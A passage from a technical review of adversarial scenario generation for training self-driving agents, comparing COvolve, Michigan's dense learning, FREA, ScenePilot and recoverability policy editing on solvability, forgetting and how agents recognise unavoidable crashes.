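COvolve rewards its environment generator when the policies fail, so, as with a purely hostile generator, the reward favors unsolvable scenarios. Sygkounas and colleagues restrict the generator with written instructions and checks. For driving, the prompt requires at least one feasible driving strategy in every environment and forbids other road users from forcing an unavoidable collision. It also rules out buses and lorries, which might block the road, and requires a longer time limit when the task gets harder. The language model must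 not change a safeguard against pedestrians walking into the side of the car. Other code detects traffic jams and gets the cars moving again.

The checks are stronger in the mazes, where a search algorithm confirms that a route to the goal exists before the environment is accepted. Sygkounas and colleagues describe no comparable search for driving. Instructing a language model to create solvable scenarios does not ensure that they are solvable, since the model may not correctly predict how a dozen moving cars and pedestrians will interact. The team suggests using regret in future work.

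The policy prompt sets a low top speed of 25 km/h, which probably makes many crashes avoidable that would not be at higher speeds. At 25 km/h, the best driver in the earlier braking example would stop in about five metres, but still could not stop in time for a pedestrian who stepped out two metres ahead.

Unsolvable environments are particularly harmful to the equilibrium calculation. Suppose the payoff table above gained a third scenario that both policies always fail. Every mixture would then have a worst success rate of 0, so always using A would score the same as the 40–60 mixture. The linear program could return either, so it would no longer protect against forgetting. COvolve could avoid this by leaving out any environment that no stored policy has ever solved, but this would also leave out solvable environments that are still too difficult for the policies.

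Some of the policies' judgement about danger is visible in their code. The best driving policy distinguishes a car parked at the kerb from one stopped in traffic. It passes the parked car only if the oncoming lane is clear, and otherwise waits. The policy prompt also asks for a controlled stop whenever the situation is uncertain. These rules are for avoiding unsafe manoeuvres while there is still time. They do not cover a crash that is already unavoidable, and COvolve's scoring gives no credit for making such a crash less severe.

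### What a mixture means for one car

COvolve draws one policy at the start of each drive and uses it until the end. With the mixture from the two-policy example, a car would use policy A on 40 per cent of its trips and policy B on the rest. A passenger whose car had drawn B would have no protection against a sudden stop. The success rate of 0.36 is an average over many trips, and no trip uses a policy with both skills.

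The mixture also guards against an opponent that looks for the agent's weaknesses, which ordinary traffic does not do. Suppose a fraction f of dangerous encounters are sudden stops and the rest involve the lorry. Policy A succeeds in 0.9f of these encounters and policy B in 0.6(1 − f), so A is better if f is above 0.4 and B if it is below. The mixture succeeds in 0.36 of encounters whatever f is, and the better single policy always does at least as well. Engineers who know how often each scenario occurs therefore have no reason to choose a policy at random. The mixture is useful when they don't know the frequencies, or when the frequencies may change.

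Switching between stored policies according to the situation would be more practical. In the example, this could achieve success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, but only if the car recognised early enough which scenario it was in. Another option is to train one new policy to imitate each stored policy where it succeeds. COvolve does neither, and its mixture is more useful in training, where it gives the generator a harder opponent, than on the road.

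### The seesaw problem

*Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Feng et al., *Nature Communications*, 2026) presents the second approach to forgetting, which keeps a single policy and changes its training data. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who co-wrote the earlier analysis of rare events, describes the underlying difficulty in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* and calls it the seesaw problem. Engineers find a problem and train the system on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new one.

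Losing old skills resembles the cycle between policies A and B, but it does not require a hostile generator. Engineers can cause it themselves by always adding data about the latest failure. According to University of Michigan Engineering, they can respond to a failure by redesigning the neural network or by changing the training data. Because a redesign is slow and expensive, they usually add more crashes to the data to show the network what to avoid.

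Liu argues that training works better when it includes near misses as well as crashes. A near miss is a dangerous situation that the car gets through without crashing, so it contains an example of a successful response. Near misses are also about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing. If every near miss were as informative as a crash, adding them would reduce the random error in what the agent learns by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000.

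Training on crashes alone leaves out what the agent can learn from its escapes. Suppose an agent meets the same dangerous situation 1,001 times, crashing once and escaping 1,000 times. If a crash has a return of −1 and an escape has a return of 0, an accurate critic predicts the average, about −0.001. The crash is then 0.999 worse than predicted, and each escape is 0.001 better. The 1,000 escapes also add up to 0.999, so together they have as much weight in training as the crash. Without the escapes, the agent learns to avoid what it did before the crash but gets no evidence about which alternative works.

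A filter can easily discard this evidence. If the largest advantages were around 1, Gigaflow's filter, with its 1 per cent threshold, would keep the crash in this example and drop all 1,000 escapes.

Near misses can mislead an agent too. If it escaped only because another driver swerved, its own action deserves no credit. Near misses and crashes are most informative when they include pairs, one of each, that began almost identically, because the near miss then shows that the crash was probably avoidable. Such pairs could help an agent learn how much room it needs. A crash without a matching near miss could be the result of either a mistake or an unsolvable scenario.

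### Selecting the data

"Dense" means that useful moments are concentrated in the data. Removing ordinary driving also removes the noise that Liu and Feng describe. The Michigan group had already used this idea for testing. It trained the surrounding vehicles to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. If a five-minute drive contained only three critical seconds, 1 per cent of its time steps would remain.

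UMTRI, the university's transportation research institute, briefly describes the newer work in *Self-driving cars*. The method generates near misses in simulation and prioritises them in training. Neither UMTRI nor University of Michigan Engineering states how close a call must be to count as a near miss, or in what proportion the team combines near misses with crashes. They also don't state whether the scenario generator learns alongside the driving agent or stays fixed. Prioritising near misses is compatible with both, so it is uncertain whether dense learning is joint training of the kind that CAT and COvolve use. The team released its code in July 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), so the method is considerably older than the published paper.

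Joint training can also aim for near misses directly. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains the driving agent and the surrounding vehicles at the same time. It judges the surrounding vehicles partly by how hard they hit the agent, measured as the maximum impulse of their collisions. A smaller impulse counts as closer to a near miss. Because the impulse is zero in both a true near miss and an uneventful drive, the framework also measures interference by counting the frames in which another vehicle obstructs the agent's view.

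### The 90 per cent improvement

The Michigan team tested its approach at Mcity, the university's test facility for automated vehicles, and reports a 90 per cent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance. Neither of the university's accounts defines safety performance or gives the figures before and after training. University of Michigan Engineering describes the gain as "up to 90%" in one place, which could mean 90 per cent was the best of several results.

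Without a definition, the 90 per cent improvement could mean very different things. If it refers to the crash rate, ten crashes over a given distance would become one. If it refers to the success rate in dangerous scenarios, it could mean an increase from 40 to 76 per cent. Failures would then fall by only 60 per cent, from 60 to 24 in every 100 scenarios. The university's other figure, a 99.9 per cent reduction in testing miles, comes from the group's earlier work on testing, not from this training method.

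Even a well-defined average would not show that the team had solved the seesaw problem, because an agent could improve greatly overall while getting worse at something it used to do well. Detecting this requires separate success rates for the old scenarios before and after each round of training, as in COvolve's payoff table.

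## Recognising when no safe solution is left: FREA and ScenePilot

Engineers can use success rates after training to see which scenarios an agent fails. On the road, the agent would have to make a similar judgement itself, before a crash. Recognising its limits could mean three things. The agent may drive so that a safe way out remains, without representing this anywhere. It may explicitly estimate whether a safe way out exists. Or it may act on such an estimate by slowing down, stopping or handing over control. These abilities do not always occur together. For example, a car that always drives very slowly can stay within its limits without estimating them, and a car can correctly estimate that no safe way out exists without changing how it drives.

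### How approach speed decides what is solvable

In the earlier braking example, the car was already travelling at 20 m/s when the obstacle appeared. Suppose instead that the obstacle always appears 20 metres ahead and the approach speed varies. A driver with reaction time t and braking deceleration a stops in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ 20

The current agent reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it can stop from speeds of up to about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The best driver reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², and can stop from speeds of up to about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h).

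| Approach speed | Current agent | Best driver |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | stops after 13.3 m | stops after 6.4 m |
| 13 m/s | hits at 9.2 m/s | stops after 14.5 m |
| 18 m/s | hits at 17.3 m/s | hits at 9.5 m/s |

The capability gap is the range from 10.6 to 15.6 m/s, where better driving would prevent the crash. Above 15.6 m/s, no policy can prevent it once the obstacle has appeared.

To stay safe, the agent needs to know its own limit as well as the physical one, because at 13 m/s a safe solution exists that this agent would not carry out. It also needs to know early, since slowing from 20 to 10.6 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 72 metres. The agent would therefore have to react to the place where an obstacle might appear, such as behind a parked lorry. An estimate that changes only when the obstacle comes into view may be correct, but at 18 m/s the agent can then only make the crash less severe.

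### How FREA learns where a way out exists

*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) presents a scenario generator based on an explicit estimate of solvability. The paper defines the largest feasible region as the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid a collision. The edge of this region is the physical boundary, applied to single moments instead of whole scenarios.

The definition starts from a violation score h(s), which is −1 if every other car is more than 0.1 metres away and 18 otherwise. The value of a state is then

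V(s) = min over π, max over t, of h(sₜ)

V(s) measures the worst moment of the drive under the best possible policy. If it is positive, every policy leads to a violation; otherwise, at least one policy avoids one.

Nobody can try every policy, so FREA learns V from 300,000 recorded interactions in the CARLA simulator. Two existing driving programs supplied 100,000 each in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied the rest while under attack. A network Q(s, a) predicts the worst violation that follows action a, using the training target

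(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max( h(s), V(s′) )

where s′ is the next state and γ is 0.98. A separate network learns V from the Q values of the recorded actions. Actions that turn out safer than V predicted get nine times the weight of actions that turn out worse. This pulls V towards the safest recorded action without relying on predictions for actions that no driver tried.

The adversary controls cars near the driving agent. Its reward is for reaching a point on the agent's route where their paths conflict, not for hitting the agent. While the agent is inside the feasible region and will still be there at the next step, the adversary learns to increase this reward. Otherwise it learns to bring the agent back into the region. (The paper's formula adds the violation term where it should subtract it, which would push the agent further out.)

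Chen and colleagues tested the adversary against Expert, one of the programs that had supplied the data. At junctions in the map Town05, Expert collided in 37.5 per cent of runs against an unconstrained adversary and 5.0 per cent against FREA. In Town02, it collided in 30.0 and 5.7 per cent. Subtracting a penalty from the adversary's reward reduced collisions less than switching its objective did, to 11.3 per cent in Town05 and 24.3 per cent in Town02. Expert avoided a collision in about 95 per cent of FREA's attacks, so those attacks were solvable even if the learned region is inaccurate. They still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic.

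### Training an agent inside the region

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained driving agents in three kinds of traffic. The table gives their collision rates.

| Training traffic | Town05, ordinary | Town05, FREA | Town02, ordinary | Town02, FREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Unconstrained adversary | 17% | 36% | 40% | 79% |
| FREA | 3% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

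Training with FREA clearly helped in Town05 but barely helped in Town02's ordinary traffic. In Town05's ordinary traffic, the FREA-trained agent took 75 seconds on its completed routes, compared with 68 for the agent trained in ordinary traffic. It also left less of its routes unfinished (1 against 4 per cent), so it was slower without being over-conservative. The agent trained against the unconstrained adversary collided more often there than the agent trained in ordinary traffic (17 against 11 per cent). This fits the team's view that unavoidable collisions hinder learning, but in the other three tests these two agents' collision rates were within three percentage points of each other.

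In FREA, only the generator used the feasibility estimate, and the agent never received it. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent stays within its limits, but not whether it can estimate them. Mei and colleagues likewise kept AlignADV's success predictor outside the agent.

### Whether the region depends on the driver

Ruan and colleagues object that FREA's region depends on the driving system under test. A better system may be able to recover from a state that this one cannot, so a generator confined to the region would miss some of the most informative failures.

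This misreads FREA's definition, because the minimum covers all policies. Chen and colleagues raise the same problem, noting that watching one fixed driver reveals only part of the region, so they collected data from different drivers. *SaFeR* (2026), a later generator that also uses the largest feasible region, repeats this reasoning.

The objection is partly right in practice, because FREA can learn only from escapes in its data. The fitting rule makes this worse. Suppose that in some state the recorded actions either escape, with a value of −1, or crash immediately, with a value of 18. With FREA's weights, V is zero or less only if at least two thirds of the recorded actions escaped, whereas the definition requires just one escape.

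Replacing 18 with 12, which the team also tried, lowers the required share in this simplified case to 57 per cent, although the choice should not matter because any positive number marks a violation equally well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region is unstable under different settings and attribute this mainly to limited data. The calculation suggests that more data from the same drivers would not fully solve the problem.

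### ScenePilot's two signals

ScenePilot, from Ruan and colleagues, looks for scenarios that are physically solvable but that a fixed driving agent fails. It calculates physical feasibility directly from the positions and speeds of the cars:

σ = 1 − √( x² + y² )

Here x and y measure how far the gap between the cars falls short along and across the agent's direction of travel. Each is a fraction of the distance needed to brake in that direction, after allowing for how far the car could still swerve. A score of zero or more counts as solvable and a negative score as unsolvable.

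This quick geometric estimate can overstate how solvable a scenario is. If the gap is 60 per cent too short in both directions, σ is 1 − √0.72 = 0.15, which counts as solvable even though braking alone would not be enough in either direction. The estimate also doesn't require any driver to demonstrate the escape, unlike asymmetric self-play, where the teacher has to do so.

The other signal, φ, is the risk that this particular agent will crash. A small network learns it from the agent's drives. Its training target is 1 at a collision and otherwise 0.95 times the predicted risk one frame later, plus a term for closeness that speeds up learning. Without that term, a crash that is certain to happen has a risk of 0.60 one second ahead and 0.21 three seconds ahead. A low value can therefore mean that a crash is unlikely or that it is still seconds away.

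The generator solves

maximise J_φ, subject to J_σ ≥ ε

where J_φ and J_σ are the discounted sums of the two signals over a drive. If σ is below ε in the current or next frame, the generator learns to restore feasibility, and otherwise it learns to increase the risk. During training ε cycles through eight levels up to 0.35, so the generator explores different distances from the physical boundary. The collision rate was 37.6 per cent with ε below 0.1, 7.0 per cent between 0.3 and 0.35, and zero at 0.35. For this agent, then, failures were common near the estimated physical limit and disappeared once there was enough room.

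### A physical boundary with a weak driver

Ruan and colleagues' boundary assumes an ideal driver who reacts instantly but brakes at no more than 3.0 m/s², although they describe it as independent of the controller. With the obstacle 20 metres ahead, that driver can stop from up to 11.0 m/s, which is barely faster than the current agent's 10.6 and well below the best driver's 15.6. If braking were the only option, most of the capability gap in the example would count as unsolvable.

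*Dynasto* (2026), a testing method that rewards an adversary only for valid collisions, uses a reaction time of 0.2 seconds where an earlier method used zero. With braking at 8 m/s², this lowers the highest safe speed in the example from 17.9 to 16.4 m/s. Whether a safe solution exists also depends on which manoeuvres are permitted. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real car avoided an obstacle with a drifting U-turn in conditions where automatic emergency braking and steering fail. The researchers had to plan the manoeuvre in advance because it needed so much computation, so it was physically possible but not yet available to a car that meets the obstacle unexpectedly.

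An agent trained on a generator's labels could therefore learn that a scenario has no safe solution when a car that brakes harder would have one. Any test of whether an agent recognises unsolvable scenarios has to state which driver and which manoeuvres define what is physically solvable.

### Fine-tuning, and agents that stop

ScenePilot's attacks caused collisions in 89.3 per cent of test runs, compared with 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, the strongest competing generator. The team kept only the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training episodes on each route, so these rates apply only to selected attacks.

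Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on the generated scenarios, separately for each of eight scenario types. On routes held out from fine-tuning, its average collision rate fell from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent after fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenarios. ScenePilot's advantage came from a few types, such as lane changes, where its agent had a collision rate of 12.5 per cent and ChatScene's had 55 per cent. For obstacles on a straight road, ChatScene's agent did better, with a rate of 5 per cent against 20 per cent for ScenePilot's. Each type had only about 40 test cases.

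ScenePilot warns that long fine-tuning can produce an agent that stops driving. It therefore uses the saved version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30 per cent of the route. That threshold excludes an agent that never sets off, but not one that halts soon after the attack. The agent's overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so most drives probably continued. Still, the warning applies even though ScenePilot had already constrained the training scenarios for feasibility.

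The agent's inputs could explain such stopping. It receives its speed, its turning rate, the distance to the next waypoint and a yes-or-no signal for a vehicle in front, but not the distance to that vehicle or how fast the gap is closing. Training therefore cannot teach it to tell an encounter with plenty of room from one with none, and stopping whenever a vehicle appears may be close to the best it can do.

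### A driver that estimates whether it can recover

FREA and ScenePilot give their estimates to the generator. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, give theirs to the car. They start with a finished driving policy, leave it unchanged and train two further networks:

- F(s) estimates whether the existing policy will stay safe from state s onwards.
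- G(s) estimates whether a correction can bring the car back to a state that the existing policy can handle. In theory it is βᵏ if the fastest safe recovery takes k steps, with β below 1, and 0 if there is none.

In the obstacle example, an accurate F would be low above 10.6 m/s, while G could remain positive up to 15.6 m/s. Together, F and G therefore distinguish what the agent can handle alone from what it could handle with a correction. When F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, the system adds a learned correction to the planned path. It stops correcting when F rises above 0.9.

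Guan and Li tested this on 1,708 recorded traffic scenarios from the nuPlan dataset. The existing policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole policy with reinforcement learning on the same unsafe training scenarios. The counts below are calculated from their results.

| Policy | Failures among the 244 | New failures among the other 1,464 | All failures |
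|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244 | 0 | 244 |
| With learned correction | 127 | 13 | 140 |
| Whole policy fine-tuned | 133 | 593 | 726 |

The abstract's figure of 48 per cent fewer safety incidents is based only on the 117 repaired scenarios. The reduction is 43 per cent once the 13 new failures are included. Fine-tuning only on failures repaired nearly as many scenarios but tripled the total number of failures, because the policy lost skills it already had.

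In one test scenario, a fallback that always brakes would have chosen the wrong action. The car is slowing for a red light when another vehicle moves in from the side, and F falls below 0.3 about five seconds before the original policy crashes. Under that policy, the car brakes harder and is hit. Under the corrected policy, it accelerates slightly, from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and gets through. The corrected policy made three brief corrections, and the car crashed when Guan and Li removed either of the first two.

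When F and G are both low, recovery seems impossible, and the original policy continues unless the correction is already active, even if braking could soften the crash. A low G does not prove that no safe solution exists, since the car might stay safe without returning to states the original policy can handle. The correction never switched on in 17 per cent of the originally unsafe scenarios. Guan and Li do not separate hopeless cases from missed warnings, and no privileged expert attempted the 127 scenarios that remained unsafe.

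The correction also gave false alarms, switching on in 5.8 per cent of the scenarios that the original policy handled safely. If one drive in a thousand were unsafe and these rates held, about 98.6 per cent of the drives with an alarm would have been safe anyway. That is tolerable for a brief correction, which left average driving scores within half a point of their original values, but it would not be if every alarm stopped the car or called for a human driver.

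### Warnings that exist, and warnings that come too late

A driving policy may hold information about danger without using it. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports early signs of failure in the internal representations of existing driving policies. A separate network uses these representations to predict whether a failure will happen soon, without changing the policy. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, finds that policies with good driving results, whether trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, often fail to predict the movements of surrounding vehicles in time during near-collisions. The findings are compatible, since a policy can represent a general sign of danger without predicting where the other car will go.

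Late recognition was the main cause of simulated failures in *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), a system in which an automated copilot takes over from a human driver. The system failed in 7.0 per cent of simulated runs and 13.0 per cent of real ones. On tracks with sudden sharp bends, the risk score correctly crossed its threshold, but only after the car had entered a state from which the copilot could not recover within its planning horizon.

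Fallbacks can be much simpler than a learned recovery. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety layer checks the actions of an agent merging onto a highway. If a proposed action breaks the safety condition, the layer replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle. This works without retraining the agent, but even the least risky available action may lead to a crash.

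None of these systems trained the agent jointly with a scenario generator. The teams behind the jointly trained agents discussed so far didn't test whether their agents could tell solvable scenarios from unsolvable ones. Gigaflow's critic comes closest to making this distinction, but a low prediction doesn't necessarily mean that a scenario is unsolvable.

Researchers could test the agent's estimates directly by varying the obstacle's distance and the approach speed, calculating in advance which combinations are solvable, and recording the agent's estimate before each outcome. If the estimates are accurate, about one in five cases given a 20 per cent chance of escape should end safely. The same runs would show whether the agent slows down before reaching its own limit and whether it keeps its speed when there is ample room.

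### Whether to train on unsolvable scenarios

Guan and Li argue against optimising a policy in states from which it cannot recover. No action there can achieve the goal, so the updates add noise and interfere with learning in other states. Results from asymmetric self-play support this, because without its solvability term the method produced overly evasive students.

An estimator cannot learn to recognise hopeless states if all its training examples end safely, but removing unsolvable scenarios still leaves some of these states in training. Every crash in a solvable scenario ends with a stretch in which nothing can prevent it. Ruan and colleagues leave out the last 0.8 seconds before impact for this reason when they check for physically invalid frames. An agent that brakes too late from 13 m/s moves from a state where it can avoid the crash to one where it cannot, and an estimator needs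 to learn from that change. Such examples become rarer as the agent improves, and because they come from its own mistakes, they may not prepare it for a lorry that pulls out with no warning.

The policy and the estimator can be trained on different data. FREA's estimator learned from both safe and unsafe drives. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) trained a similar estimator on data in which 35 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. A generator could therefore keep unsolvable scenarios for training an estimator and give them little weight in training the policy. If the policy is also meant to make unavoidable crashes less severe, it needs some unsolvable scenarios too.

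Whether a scenario is solvable also depends on when it begins. A scenario that starts with the car doing 18 m/s and an obstacle 20 metres ahead is unsolvable. If it starts 100 metres earlier, it becomes solvable, because the agent can slow down first. A solvability filter would then keep the scenario, and the agent could learn to approach the obstacle slowly enough to avoid a collision.

Even this can teach over-conservative driving if the generator produces the danger too often. Slowing from 15 to 10.6 m/s over a 100-metre stretch adds about 2.8 seconds, ignoring the time spent changing speed. With a penalty of 1 per second and 500 per crash, slowing increases the expected reward if it prevents a crash on more than about one pass in 180. If the generator places an obstacle there on every tenth pass, the agent learns to slow down. If the obstacle appears on only one real pass in 10,000, slowing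 down lowers the expected reward. Every scenario here is solvable from the start, so a solvability filter would not correct the problem.

The agent's estimate of danger would be too high for the same reason. It would need adjusting on traffic where events occur at realistic frequencies, separate from the generator's scenarios. *SEVI* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning outside simulation, takes a related step, using data held out from training to set the levels of risk and uncertainty at which a recovery policy takes over. The uncertainty threshold is useful because a risk estimate may be wrong despite high confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training data. For a jointly trained driver, such situations could include the unsolvable scenarios its generator had left out.
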